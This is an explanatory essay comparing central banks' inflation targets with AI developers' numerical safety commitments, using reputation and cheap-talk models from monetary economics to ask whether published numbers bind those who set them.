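# Do published numerical targets discipline those who set them? Inflation targeting and the safety commitments of AI developers

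## What inflation targets and numerical safety commitments are

An inflation target is a published number or range for inflation that a central bank commits to meeting over a stated period. New Zealand adopted the first one in 1990, and dozens of countries have followed. A numerical safety commitment is a published number that an AI developer says its models, tests or spending will meet. It might cap how often a model answers dangerous questions, or set how soon the developer must retest a model. The first policy to contain such commitments appeared in September 2023.

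In both cases, an organisation that knows far more than the public announces a number in advance and invites people to hold it to that number, although it may later want to do something else. Economists have had more than thirty years to find out whether announcing an inflation target changes anything. The record for AI developers is short, and for some of their numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether it kept to them.

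### What a central bank controls

A central bank influences prices indirectly, by setting the terms on which commercial banks get money from it, nowadays mostly through one short-term interest rate. When that rate goes up, mortgages and business loans cost more, people spend less, and sellers find it harder to raise prices. In New Zealand the rate is called the Official Cash Rate, which the Reserve Bank of New Zealand describes as in effect the "wholesale" price of borrowed money. Before 1999 the Reserve Bank instead used the quantity of "settlement cash", a special kind of money available to the banking system, according to *Legislating for independence*, an entry in Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia.

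Monetary policy takes time to work. King (2024), a former governor of the Bank of England, writes in *Inflation Targets* that policymakers were supposed to aim at inflation about eighteen months to two years ahead, because trying to hit the target at every moment would cause needless swings in output. A central bank that promises 2 percent inflation is therefore promising a result it can influence but not control.

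An inflation target has four parts:

- The number can be a point or a range. Canada, with inflation above 6 percent in February 1991, published a path down to 2 percent by the end of 1995, with a band of one point on either side. Britain chose a range of 1 to 4 percent in October 1992.
- The price index is the official average of prices to which the number applies. The British chancellor spoke of "underlying" inflation, which left out mortgage interest.
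- The period is the date by which, or the horizon over which, the bank has to reach the number.
- The published reports set out the bank's forecast and its reasons, so that outsiders can follow what it is doing. The Bank of England issued its first Inflation Report in February 1993.

In New Zealand and Canada, the government and the central bank negotiated the inflation target. In Britain the government sets it, while the European Central Bank and the US Federal Reserve each define their own.

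### New Zealand, March 1990

Works in Progress' *How one Kiwi tamed inflation* recounts that New Zealand's inflation rose from 6.2 to 15.4 percent between 1984 and 1985, after a new government lifted a wage freeze and devalued the currency. The finance minister, Roger Douglas, said publicly how low he wanted inflation to go, then asked the Reserve Bank and the Treasury to develop inflation goals to support that statement.

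The bank arrived at the range of 0 to 2 percent without deriving it from a model of the economy. According to Marginal Revolution's *How New Zealand invented inflation targeting* (2025), it took the top of Douglas's range and added one percentage point, because the price statistics of the day were known to overstate inflation. If a better refrigerator costs more, for example, a price index can record the whole difference as a price rise. The head of the bank's monetary policy unit recalled that the range was settled "more by osmosis than by ministerial sign-off".

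New Zealand's Parliament passed a new Reserve Bank Act in December 1989. When the Act came into force in February 1990, New Zealand became the first country to adopt inflation targeting formally, as McDermott and Williams note. The Act left the number to the governor and the minister, who had to agree on it in a document called a Policy Targets Agreement. The government could dismiss a governor who performed badly against that agreement. They signed the first one in March 1990. Under the agreement, annual inflation of 0 to 2 percent "will be taken to represent the achievement of price stability". The government printed the text in the New Zealand Gazette's *Education and Finance Notices* (1990).

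The agreement's deadline was December 1992. Inflation had already fallen below 5 percent before the new framework began, as Te Ara points out, so the agreement covered only the last few percentage points of a much longer fall.

### Expectations, persistence and credibility

King recalls that in the early years policymakers did not think announcing a target changed how monetary policy worked. Expectations became prominent later. They matter because people set many prices and wages for months ahead. A union that expects 5 percent inflation next year asks for a raise of at least 5 percent, the employer passes the cost on in higher prices, and the expectation helps cause the inflation.

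Expectations are anchored when people's forecasts of long-run inflation stay near the target while current inflation moves. If oil prices jump, someone with anchored expectations will sensibly expect higher inflation over the next few months but will not revise their forecast for five or ten years ahead.

Persistence is how long a shock to inflation lasts. If a shock pushes inflation one percentage point above its usual level, and a fixed fraction *r* of the gap survives from each quarter to the next, the gap after *n* quarters is *r*ⁿ points. With *r* = 0.4, the gap starts at 1 and falls to 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064, while with *r* = 0.2 it falls to 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008. The gaps in all quarters add up to 1/(1 − *r*), which is 1.67 in the first case and 1.25 in the second. Without the initial one-point shock, the totals are 0.67 and 0.25. If inflation is measured at an annual rate, the shock raises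 the price level by about 0.42 percent in the first case and 0.31 percent in the second.

Anchoring should lower *r*, since people who treat a shock as temporary do not build it into next year's wages. Inferring anchoring from a fall in *r* is less safe, because persistence also falls if the central bank reacts faster or if the shocks in a given decade happen to be short-lived.

Credibility is how strongly others believe that a commitment will be kept. A central bank earns it partly through a record of inflation near the target and partly, in King's view, through explanations that people find sensible. He complains that standard economic models came to assume perfect credibility whatever the bank did, an assumption he calls "misleading at best and dangerous at worst".

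One reason to doubt a promise is time inconsistency, which means that the promise is best to make now but tempting to break later. A central bank wants workers to expect low inflation. Once they have signed wage contracts on that basis, a little extra inflation makes labour cheaper and raises employment for a while, so the bank has a reason to allow it. A developer that promises to hold back any model that fails a safety test may face a similar temptation when a finished model narrowly fails and a rival is about to release its own.

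### Safety frameworks and the numbers in them

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and responding to severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Most frameworks have an "if-then" structure: if a model reaches a stated capability, then the developer must have stated protections in place before going further.

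Sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Developers write their own thresholds, mostly in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for weapons was a model's ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use them. Microsoft defends such wording by arguing that it leaves flexibility while the science is young.

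How many frameworks contain no number at all depends on what counts, since a framework without a numerical risk threshold may still include numbers in a testing schedule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a count. It scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, and eight of them got 10 percent or less on quantitative risk thresholds, meaning the topic was absent or barely acknowledged. A typical phrase was "meaningful uplift", with no definition of how much uplift is meaningful. Numbers are therefore the exception, and those that exist are of four kinds.

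A limit on the probability of harm would most closely resemble an inflation target, such as "less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that our models cause an event with a thousand deaths". Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve developers combined a probability with a severity. OpenAI came as near as anyone by defining severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm would be too high. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, offers an explanation in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Nuclear engineers can often start from historical failure rates of components, whereas numerical estimates for AI, where they exist at all, often rest on consulting experts. The association's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) accepts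 that capability thresholds measure risk less directly than risk thresholds do, but capability thresholds have still become the most common type.

A test score is easier to produce. Magic, a company that builds coding models, promised that once a model exceeded 50 percent accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a public programming benchmark, it would add a full set of dangerous-capability tests to its policy before substantial further development. This score is a trigger for action, so exceeding it is not a failure. A score can also be a ceiling. For example, xAI set a limit under which its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions.

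Numbers for timing or procedure determine when the developer must act. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a comprehensive assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one so assessed, and defined this as a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements after training. (Effective compute is the computing power that goes into a model, adjusted for more efficient algorithms.) The Korean company Naver aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

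A promise to devote a share of resources to safety is a commitment about inputs. In a well-known case, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

Some published figures look like commitments but are not. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newer monitoring of its models adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. That figure describes current overhead, and OpenAI would break no promise if it fell to 10 percent. Some thresholds also fit the four kinds badly. OpenAI's most serious level for self-improving AI includes achieving a generation's worth of progress in one fifth of the time it took in 2024. This is a trigger like Magic's, but the company would have to judge whether it had been met from the pace of its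 own research instead of from a test.

### Three obstacles to verification

Verification is an outsider's ability to find out whether a commitment was kept. It can fail because nobody can observe the outcome, because outsiders can't observe the effort, or because the wording leaves unclear what counts as keeping the commitment.

| Published number | Outcome hidden? | Effort hidden? | Wording open? |
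|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation target | No | Partly | A little |
| Probability of harm | Yes | Largely | Partly |
| Score on a test | Unless published | Largely | Often |
| Date for a report | No | Largely | No |
| New test after so much more computing | Yes | Largely | Partly |
| Share of resources | No outcome promised | Yes | Often |

Inflation is easy to check because a statistics office publishes the index every month or quarter. A central bank's effort is harder to judge. Anybody can look up the interest rate, but a bank that made sensible decisions can still miss its target because of a shock, and a careless one can hit it by luck. New Zealand therefore assessed the governor mainly on the quality of the bank's judgements. Stating the target as a range also caused some trouble. King asks whether 2.9 percent was as acceptable as 2, and what the real difference was between 2.9 and 3.1.

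A probability of harm, by contrast, is hard to check against outcomes. If one developer's true risk of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 per year and another's is 1 in 1,000, their chances of going ten years without one are 99.9 percent and 99.0 percent. An outsider could therefore learn almost nothing from a quiet decade about which developer is riskier, and waiting for better evidence is unattractive. Anyone checking such a number would have to check the argument behind it instead. OpenAI now describes structured arguments of this kind, known as safety cases, as something to build towards, and concedes in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

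Test scores look precise, and the developer can certainly observe them, but outsiders can do so only if the developer publishes the result or if they have both the test and the model. METR warns that evaluations can badly underestimate a model unless the testers work at drawing out what it can do, so a low score may reflect a safe model or too little effort by the testers. The wording of a limit also has to settle details such as whether the developer may run the test again, because chance affects the score. With a ceiling of 5 percent and a test of 100 questions, a model whose true rate is 7 percent would score under the limit about one time in six.

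It is easy to check whether a company published a report on time, but a thin report meets the deadline as well as a thorough one. A fourfold increase in effective compute is harder to check because it depends on training details that companies mostly keep private. A commitment to devote a share of resources to safety promises only effort, and the accounts that would show that effort are private. How much it requires also depends on which total the share is taken from, what period it covers, and which projects count as safety work.

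Honest people can agree on the exact definition of a threshold and still disagree about whether it has been crossed. Anthropic's 2026 policy has a threshold that depends on "double the rate of progress" in AI, which the company defines exactly. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, the normal gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or 81-fold. Applying this definition takes judgment, because the baseline is partly the rate that Anthropic would have expected without AI's help, and it must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the speed-up.

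### Behaviour and expectations

Publishing a numerical target might change how the institution that sets it behaves, and it might change what other people expect, but either can happen without the other. If a central bank would have aimed for 2 percent inflation anyway, announcing the target doesn't change its conduct, but firms and unions may plan differently once they know. A central bank with a bad reputation may announce a target and raise interest rates to meet it, yet find that nobody believes the target until inflation has fallen.

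A central bank's inflation target is easier to hit when people believe it, because their expectations feed into prices. An AI model, however, does not become safer because the public thinks it is. A published rule that makes a developer test more carefully is useful even if no outsider notices, but a figure that changes nothing inside the company may do harm if it leads customers or legislators to relax.

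The evidence differs too. To judge whether a target changed a central bank's behaviour, economists look at its interest-rate decisions and the inflation that followed, and they have to guess what the bank would have done without the target. They can measure people's inflation expectations with surveys, or infer investors' expectations from bond prices. For a developer, the equivalent questions are whether it tested, delayed or spent differently because of its number, and whether anyone outside changed their plans in response.

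## The case that a published number binds its author

This view starts from *Rules Rather than Discretion*, in which Kydland and Prescott (1977) imagined a government that wants what its citizens want and knows exactly what its policies will do. Even such a government will usually end up with a worse outcome if it takes the best available action at each moment than if it follows a well-chosen rule. This is because people act today on what they expect the government to do later. By the time the government chooses, those actions are in the past, and it has no reason to consider how its choice influenced them.

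One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. A government could announce that it will never build dams there, and people who believed this would live elsewhere. But anyone can see that the government will want to protect houses once they exist, so people build them, and the army's engineers then build the dams. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" after Twenty-Five Years*, points out that this was surprising because it requires no greedy ruler or clash of interests, and can happen even in a society where all households are identical.

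Kydland and Prescott thought the same thing happened with inflation, because there was "no mechanism to induce future policymakers" to take account of what people had expected of them. Economists call such a mechanism a commitment device. *Resisting the Siren Song of Easy Money* (Kovner, 2026) gives the example of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the sirens. A published number is a much weaker constraint, since a central bank with an inflation target can still set whatever interest rate it likes. If the number binds the bank at all, it does so by discouraging some choices.

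### The model and its numbers

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, asked whether the fear of losing a reputation could be expensive enough. In a simple version of the model, the central bank's loss in each period is

loss = ½π² + ½w(y − k)²

where π is inflation, y is output relative to its normal level, k is the output the bank would like, and w is how much it cares about output. Output rises above normal only when inflation is higher than people expected, so y = π − πᵉ, where πᵉ is expected inflation. The bank wants more than normal output (k is above zero) because taxes and unemployment benefits discourage work, so that even private citizens would be glad of a boost.

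Let w = 0.5 and k = 4. If the bank takes people's expectations as given, its best choice is π = (4 + πᵉ)/3. When people expect zero inflation, it chooses 1.33 percent. If they expect 1.33, it chooses 1.78, and if they expect 1.78, it chooses 1.93. The process settles at 2 percent, where inflation matches what people expect. This is the outcome under discretion, meaning that the bank chooses afresh each period and is not bound by a promise. The bank ends up with 2 percent inflation and output no higher than normal.

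| What the bank does | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no promise (discretion) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Promises zero and keeps to it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Promises zero, wins trust, then breaks the promise | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |

The last row shows the temptation to break a trusted promise. Doing so lowers the bank's loss from 4 to 2.67, a gain of 1.33, but the bank can do this only once if people then stop believing it. From the next period on, it is back to discretion and loses 6 instead of 4 in every period. If the bank values each period at a fraction β of the one before, these extra losses of 2 per period have a present value of 2β/(1 − β), which equals the gain of 1.33 when β is 0.4. A bank whose β is 0.4 or more will therefore keep its promise without a law or outside enforcer.

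That threshold applies if the public never forgives. If the public withholds its trust for only one period, β has to be at least 0.67. If it does so for two, β has to be at least about 0.46, so even a fairly short memory provides most of the discipline that a permanent one would.

Barro and Gordon's own version is less encouraging. They assume that punishment lasts one period and that each extra point of surprise inflation is worth as much as the last. (The squared output term used above is closer to their companion paper.) Under these assumptions, a bank that breaks a promise of zero inflation gains exactly as much as it loses from the next period's punishment, before discounting. Any bank that discounts the future at all will therefore break the promise, and because people know this, they do not believe it.

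The bank can credibly make a less ambitious promise, because raising the promised inflation rate reduces the temptation to break the promise faster than it reduces the punishment for breaking it. If discretion would produce 2 percent inflation, the lowest rate that the bank can credibly promise is 2(1 − β)/(1 + β), which is 0.67 percent when β is 0.5 and 0.11 percent when β is 0.9. This implies that a modest target the author will keep is worth more than an ideal one that everybody expects it to drop.

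The reputation argument has two weaknesses, both of which Barro and Gordon acknowledge. The model does not determine how long the public will distrust a bank that breaks its promise, and the length of that distrust affects which promises are believable. The argument also fails if everybody knows when the last period will be. The bank will break its promise in that period because it has no future to protect. Its reputation is then no reason to keep the promise in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

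### Why publish a number?

In the model, everybody knows exactly what the bank promised. A real central bank that promises only "price stability" can have 4 percent inflation and argue that this is stable enough, or that it soon will be. A numerical target leaves little room for that argument.

Several countries published targets for money growth in the 1970s, but those in the United States, Canada and Britain did not bind. According to Mishkin's *Inflation Targeting* (2006), the three central banks targeted several measures of money at once, often overshot without making up for it later, and obscured the reasons. Mishkin also gives a less damning explanation, that the link between money and inflation had broken down, so taking the targets seriously would have been a mistake. Either way, an inflation target is an improvement, because the public understands prices far better than monetary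 aggregates and inflation is what people care about.

A clear standard is of little use if missing it has no consequences. In *Credibility and monetary policy*, a lecture he gave in 1994 as the Bank of England's chief economist, King argued that a plan should be credible because people can see that the authorities will have a reason to carry it out, not because people trust them. On his account, announcing an inflation target creates such a reason by attaching a penalty to failure, such as political embarrassment, a damaged reputation or, in New Zealand, the loss of the governor's job. King preferred this to a fixed rule for setting interest rates because a shock will eventually make any fixed rule foolish to follow, and people know this.

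The advocates' fullest statement is *Inflation Targeting* (Bernanke, Laubach and colleagues, 2001). Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, and his co-authors call the approach "constrained discretion", because the target constrains policy over the long run but leaves the central bank free to respond to unemployment or an oil shock in the meantime. If the bank wants to stimulate the economy, it has to work out and publish how this will affect inflation later. Central bankers dislike admitting that they may miss their target or hearing that their forecasts are biased, so having to publish gives them a reason to hold back. Bernanke and his co-authors concede that this is weaker than an ironclad rule would be, if anyone could ever implement one.

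An obvious reply, which Mishkin credits to the economist Bennett McCallum, is that a central banker who knows that surprise inflation is self-defeating can "just not do it" and so doesn't need a number to stop them. Mishkin accepts the point but argues that the temptation comes from politicians, who pressure central bankers even though the bankers understand time inconsistency.

A published number may be useful mainly as an argument for people inside the institution who already want to keep to it. Bernanke and colleagues describe a government that presses for lower interest rates before an election. With a target in place, the central bank has to state publicly how much inflation the stimulus may cause, and the government has to defend accepting it. Central bankers tend to see themselves as defenders of the currency, and the target helps them win support from the public and the financial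 world. This seems to be the most plausible part of the advocates' case, since the number only has to strengthen one side of an existing argument, not change anybody's mind.

Advocates also claim that a believable target gives a central bank more freedom to pursue other goals. *Inflation Targeting* (Bernanke 1999), a short summary of the book's research, gives the example of Germany, whose central bank published money targets but behaved much like an inflation targeter. The public was so confident in its commitment to low inflation that the bank could at times stabilise output or the exchange rate without raising inflation expectations.

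King (1997) noted in *The inflation target five years on* that British inflation had averaged 2.8 percent since the target's introduction, but he warned against confusing correlation with causation.

### Reputation when control is imperfect

In Barro and Gordon's model, the public can spot a breach immediately, but in reality a miss may be bad luck. Kostadinov and Roldán (2024), in *Reputation and the Credibility of Inflation Plans*, allow for this in a model where a government announces a path of future inflation targets. The public does not know whether the government is committed or strategic. A committed government always aims for the targets it announced, while a strategic one may announce the same path but depart from it when that is to its advantage. The government's reputation is the probability the public assigns to its being committed. In each period the government aims for some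 rate of inflation, chance pushes the outcome up or down, and the public sees only the outcome.

Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the chance element in inflation has a standard deviation of one percentage point, and that the public thinks the two kinds of government equally likely and expects a strategic one to aim for 1.5 percent. Inflation then comes in at 1.5 percent. If the target was zero, the government's reputation falls from 50 percent to about 25 percent by Bayes' rule. If the target was 1 percent, its reputation falls only to 47 percent, because a government honestly aiming for 1 percent could easily end up with 1.5.

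In Kostadinov and Roldán's simulations, plans that are more tempting to break lose credibility faster. A strategic government departs further from a lower target. The public knows this, so it expects a strategic government and a committed one to produce quite different inflation, and it can learn more from each outcome about which kind is in charge. The best plan for a strategic government starts with fairly high inflation and gradually lowers it to a level still above zero. While today's target is higher than tomorrow's, the government gives up little by keeping to it and preserves a reputation that will be worth more later. When the government controls inflation less precisely and departures are harder to detect, it chooses less ambitious targets.

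A strategic government in this model cannot expect to build a reputation by hitting its targets, as central bankers like to say they do. It can only use up the reputation it has slowly. People learn nothing from its compliance if they already expect it to comply, and if they expect it to cheat, the results will on average expose it.

A government needs little initial reputation for its announced target to have an effect. The announcement does nothing if people are certain that the government is strategic, but even a slight doubt makes the government behave quite differently. Kostadinov and Roldán measure credibility on a scale where 0 means that people expect the same inflation as with no promise and 1 means that they expect the target exactly. With a vanishingly small initial reputation, the plans they simulate score roughly 0.4 to 0.6. So a target still disciplines a government that controls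 inflation imperfectly, but only partially. Their simulated government overshoots its targets even though it values the next quarter at 0.995 of the present one, far above the 0.4 needed in the simpler model.

### If-then commitments

The parallel argument for AI developers dates from 2023, when Holden Karnofsky worked with METR to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. The if-then commitments in these policies rest on the same reasoning as an inflation target, even where the threshold is not a number. The developer decides how it will respond to a dangerous model while that model is still hypothetical, before it has a finished product to sell and a reason to find the risk acceptable. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the demanding part of the promise, which is that "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development" until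 the protections are ready.

Anthropic (2026) says it intended its September 2023 policy to work inside the company as a "forcing function" that would make staff "treat important safeguards as requirements for launching (and training) new models". As the company grew, the policy would make clear to everyone that these safeguards mattered and speed up work on them. Anthropic also hoped for a "race to the top", in which other developers would introduce similar policies and these would eventually become industry standards or shape legislation.

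Besides adding safeguards when a model reached an important threshold, Anthropic hoped to use its evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. Part of its promise also relied on others from the start, because the company expected that some later safeguards, such as protection against attacks by states, would probably be too hard for one company, and it hoped that governments would be ready to help by then.

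Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explains more explicitly why a voluntary policy should have any force. He joined Anthropic full-time in 2025 but writes for himself. In his view, it is enough that "it would be embarrassing to fall short of a standard" that the company has publicly associated with safety, and that companies will work to avoid the embarrassment. Ironclad promises are not necessary. Bernanke and his co-authors make a very similar point about central bankers who hate to admit missing a target.

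Karnofsky's main example is protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Strong protection requires many departments to cooperate. Researchers have to build classifiers that detect dangerous requests, engineers have to run them cheaply in the live product, and somebody has to deal with customers whose harmless requests get blocked or who want an exemption. Many of these people have other priorities and their own opinions about what is dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without something like the policy, only some of them would have worked on the problem, and the protection would have been weak. The policy gave those who cared about it a company goal to point to, as an inflation target does for a central banker under pressure from a minister.

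Karnofsky does not hold the strongest version of the view, however. He says a voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal, and he regrets that people came to see the policy as binding the company regardless of circumstances. A rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing if its authors predicted the future well, but it can also get in the way of doing the right thing if they predicted badly. Both his account and Anthropic's appeared on the day in February 2026 when the company replaced many of its earlier commitments, so both were looking back on the policy while having to explain why it had changed.

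### The model applied to a developer

Neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky argues from Barro and Gordon's model or has endorsed the interpretation that follows. A hypothetical developer has promised not to release any model that answers more than 5 percent of restricted questions about weapons. Its new model answers 7 percent, and fixing this will take two months.

The temptation, 1.33 in the worked example, is what the developer gains by releasing the model now: two months of revenue and perhaps its lead over a rival. Unlike a central bank, which can raise output through surprise inflation only because people trusted it, a developer can gain from an early release whether or not anybody believed its promise.

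For an AI developer, the counterparts of the workers and firms that set wages and prices might be customers who chose it for its safety record, employees who joined for the same reason, legislators who have held off regulating, and rivals who accept similar limits as long as others do. If they stopped trusting the developer, the equivalent of the loss of 2 per period could be cancelled contracts, resignations, a stricter law or competitors dropping their own limits. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, warns that other companies may use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

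Whether a promise holds also depends on whether the cost of a breach grows as fast as the gain. In the central bank's model, doubling k from 4 to 8 quadruples both, so the threshold for β stays at 0.4. For a developer, the cost may not keep pace. If a much more capable AI model quadruples the gain while customers and staff react no more strongly than before, β has to be at least 0.73. A promise that held for one generation of models could then fail for the next, even though the developer's attitude to safety had not changed.

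Finally, β has to include the chance that the developer will survive to suffer the consequences. A company that values next year at 0.9 of this one, but thinks it has only a 40 percent chance of surviving that long as a serious competitor, has an effective β of 0.36, which is too low for the promise to hold even in the original example. A developer that expects the contest to be decided by a known date is in an even worse position, because it faces something like the final period that makes the promise fail in Barro and Gordon's model.

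## The case that a published number is only talk

In Barro and Gordon's model, a central bank's loss depends on inflation, output and people's expectations, but not on the bank's announcements. A bank that publishes a target of zero therefore still has the same reason to produce surprise inflation as a bank that published nothing. Sceptics argue from this that if the bank keeps its promise, something other than the announcement must give it a reason to, and that anyone who believes the target disciplines the bank has to say what that is.

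Kuttner and Posen (1999), in *Does Talk Matter After All?*, present the difficulty as a dilemma and then test it. The standard models assume that people already know what the central bank wants, so announcing an inflation goal either tells them what they already know or makes a claim they have no reason to believe.

Economists call an announcement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or by breaking it. Haubrich (1995), in *Vagueness, Credibility, and Government Policy*, contrasts it with signalling, as when a company builds an expensive headquarters to show that it means to stay. Cheap talk can still be honest. Someone selling comic books gains nothing by advertising a piano instead, so readers can trust an advertisement for comic books even though nobody would punish a false one. Cheap talk becomes unreliable when the speaker gains from being misunderstood, as a central bank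 does when workers expect less inflation than it intends.

Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, considered the argument that a published number helps people coordinate and found it "tenuous". The argument is that when the bank and the public deal with each other repeatedly, the same bank can end up with low or high inflation, depending on which people expect, and a published target could settle which. Rogoff thought people much more likely to respond to announcements "backed by concrete measures".

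### Broken promises and honest mistakes

Fear of losing its reputation could keep a central bank honest, but only if people can recognise a broken promise. Canzoneri (1984), in *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information*, studied a case in which they can't. As Rogoff explains the model, the bank sets the money supply using its own forecast of how much money people will want to hold. If the forecast is too high, prices rise more than the bank intended. The public sees the inflation but not the forecast, so a bank that inflated on purpose can claim it made an honest forecasting error.

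People can still discipline the bank if they ignore its excuses. They expect zero inflation until actual inflation passes some threshold, and then they expect high inflation for one period, whatever the cause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that forecast errors have a standard deviation of one percentage point and the threshold is 1.5 percent. A bank that honestly aims for zero will cross the threshold about 7 percent of the time, compared with about 43 percent for a bank that secretly aims for 1.33 percent. The extra risk of punishment may be enough to deter cheating, but the public will sometimes punish an honest bank too.

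Rogoff doubts that people behave like this. In the model, everybody knows that the bank never cheats, yet they have to keep punishing it because it would start cheating if they let honest mistakes pass. If they could confirm the bank's forecast, they would not need to punish it for errors. With a published target, people can see that inflation has crossed a threshold, but not why.

### Why an authority may prefer ambiguity

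Cukierman and Meltzer (1986), in *A Theory of Ambiguity, Credibility, and Inflation under Discretion and Asymmetric Information*, asked whether a central bank would want people to see its priorities clearly. In their model, the policymaker's priorities shift over time between stimulating the economy and preventing inflation, and only the policymaker knows when. Imprecise control of the money supply hides these shifts, because people cannot tell a change of priorities from an accidental error.

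Rogoff gives a small example of why this helps. Let the bank's loss be ½π² − x(π − πᵉ), where x is the value it puts on surprise inflation this year. Its best choice is always π = x. Suppose x is equally likely to be 0 or 2.

- If people know x, they expect exactly the inflation they get. The bank's loss is 0 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 2, so it averages 1.
- If people don't know x, they always expect 1 percent. When x is 2, a one-point surprise worth 2 cancels the cost of the inflation. When x is 0, inflation comes in a point below expectations, which the bank doesn't mind. Its average loss is 0.

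People's forecasts are right on average in both cases. The bank gains only because it can choose when to surprise them, and Cukierman and Meltzer do not claim that society gains too. In their model, a policymaker is more likely to choose ambiguity if its objectives are uncertain or it cares little about the future. The authorities that most need a precise target may therefore be the least willing to adopt one. Rogoff suggests that secrecy may suit a bank already stuck with high inflation better than one whose promises people believe.

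A central bank can also be vague for an innocent reason, because it is unsure of its forecasts. In *Reputation for Confidence*, Gati and Handlan (2025) model a bank that speaks less precisely as its uncertainty grows, and find that the Federal Reserve's communication largely fits this pattern.

### Why people may not believe a precise announcement

Stein (1989) argues in *Cheap Talk and the Fed* that a central bank that wants to manipulate expectations cannot announce its goals both precisely and credibly, but can credibly announce a range. Haubrich illustrates this with a regulator that alone knows what level of risk it prefers for banks. On a scale of 0 to 24 (Haubrich uses fractions), suppose the banks always want a level 1 higher than the regulator does. If the regulator prefers 13 and says so, they will choose 14, so it would do better to announce 12 and have them choose 13. But the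 banks can work this out and add 2 instead of 1, which gives the regulator a reason to announce 11, and so on. The banks end up believing no exact figure, although both sides would benefit if the regulator could make itself understood.

Now suppose the regulator can say only "low" (0 to 12), "medium" (12 to 20) or "high" (20 to 24). The banks choose a number one above the middle of the announced range, which gives 7, 17 or 23. A regulator that prefers 13 gets 17 if it truthfully says "medium" and 7 if it says "low" to hold the banks back. It tells the truth because 17 is closer to 13 than 7 is.

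Conlon, in *Can the government talk cheap?*, objects that nothing stops the regulator from telling a smaller lie. If it announced "10 to 20" and the banks believed this, they would choose 16 instead of 17. Stein's result holds only if a slightly unusual announcement changes people's beliefs sharply, which Conlon finds implausible. Haubrich calls the theory "intriguing, but not entirely compelling". The working paper *When and how much to talk* concludes that even an imprecise announcement means something only if there is some way to bind the central bank.

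Stein's argument is also an imperfect fit for inflation targets, because the central bank in his model describes what it privately wants, whereas a target commits the bank to a result that a statistics office will later publish.

In August 2020 the Federal Reserve said that it would seek inflation averaging 2 percent over time, but it did not specify the period. Its chair, Jerome Powell, said that "we are not tying ourselves to a particular mathematical formula". Jia and Wu (2023), in *Average inflation targeting*, show why such a promise is useful but tempting to break. If people believe that high inflation this year will lead to below-target inflation next year, their lower expectations reduce inflation now. By next year the bank has already had this benefit, so it does better to return to ordinary inflation targeting.

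Jia and Wu then simulated whether people would see through a bank that announces averaging but never practises it. People with different beliefs about the policy meet in pairs and compare their estimates of current inflation and output, and whoever did worse adopts the other's belief. A bank that left the averaging period open kept more believers than one that specified two, three or four years. After the first few years, it also achieved the best results for the economy. But "credibility" in this simulation is the share of people who believe the bank's false announcement, so the finding gives an honest bank little reason to be vague.

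Precision can cause problems without any deceit. Wake Forest University's *New economic research suggests less can be more in Federal Reserve announcements* (2026) describes a study by Lakdawala, Seo and Shim, which found that between 1994 and 2025 bond markets reacted more strongly to news when the Fed's guidance was more precise. Lakdawala compares this to a friend who arrives at 12:10, which is fine if they promised "around noon" but worrying if they promised 12:02. But the study is about guidance on future interest rates, and he thinks the Fed can still be clear about its goals.

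### How much verification a promise needs

The worked example of a central bank that promises zero inflation assumed that people always notice a breach. Suppose instead that they notice a single breach with probability q, and that they never mistake a kept promise for a broken one. Breaking the promise still gains the bank 1.33, but it now expects to lose only a fraction q of the future cost. The promise holds if

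1.33 ≤ q × 2β/(1 − β)

where β is again the weight the bank puts on the next period.

| β | Future cost if people notice | Lowest q at which the promise holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 38 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 4.67 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 0.36 | 1.13 | None is high enough |

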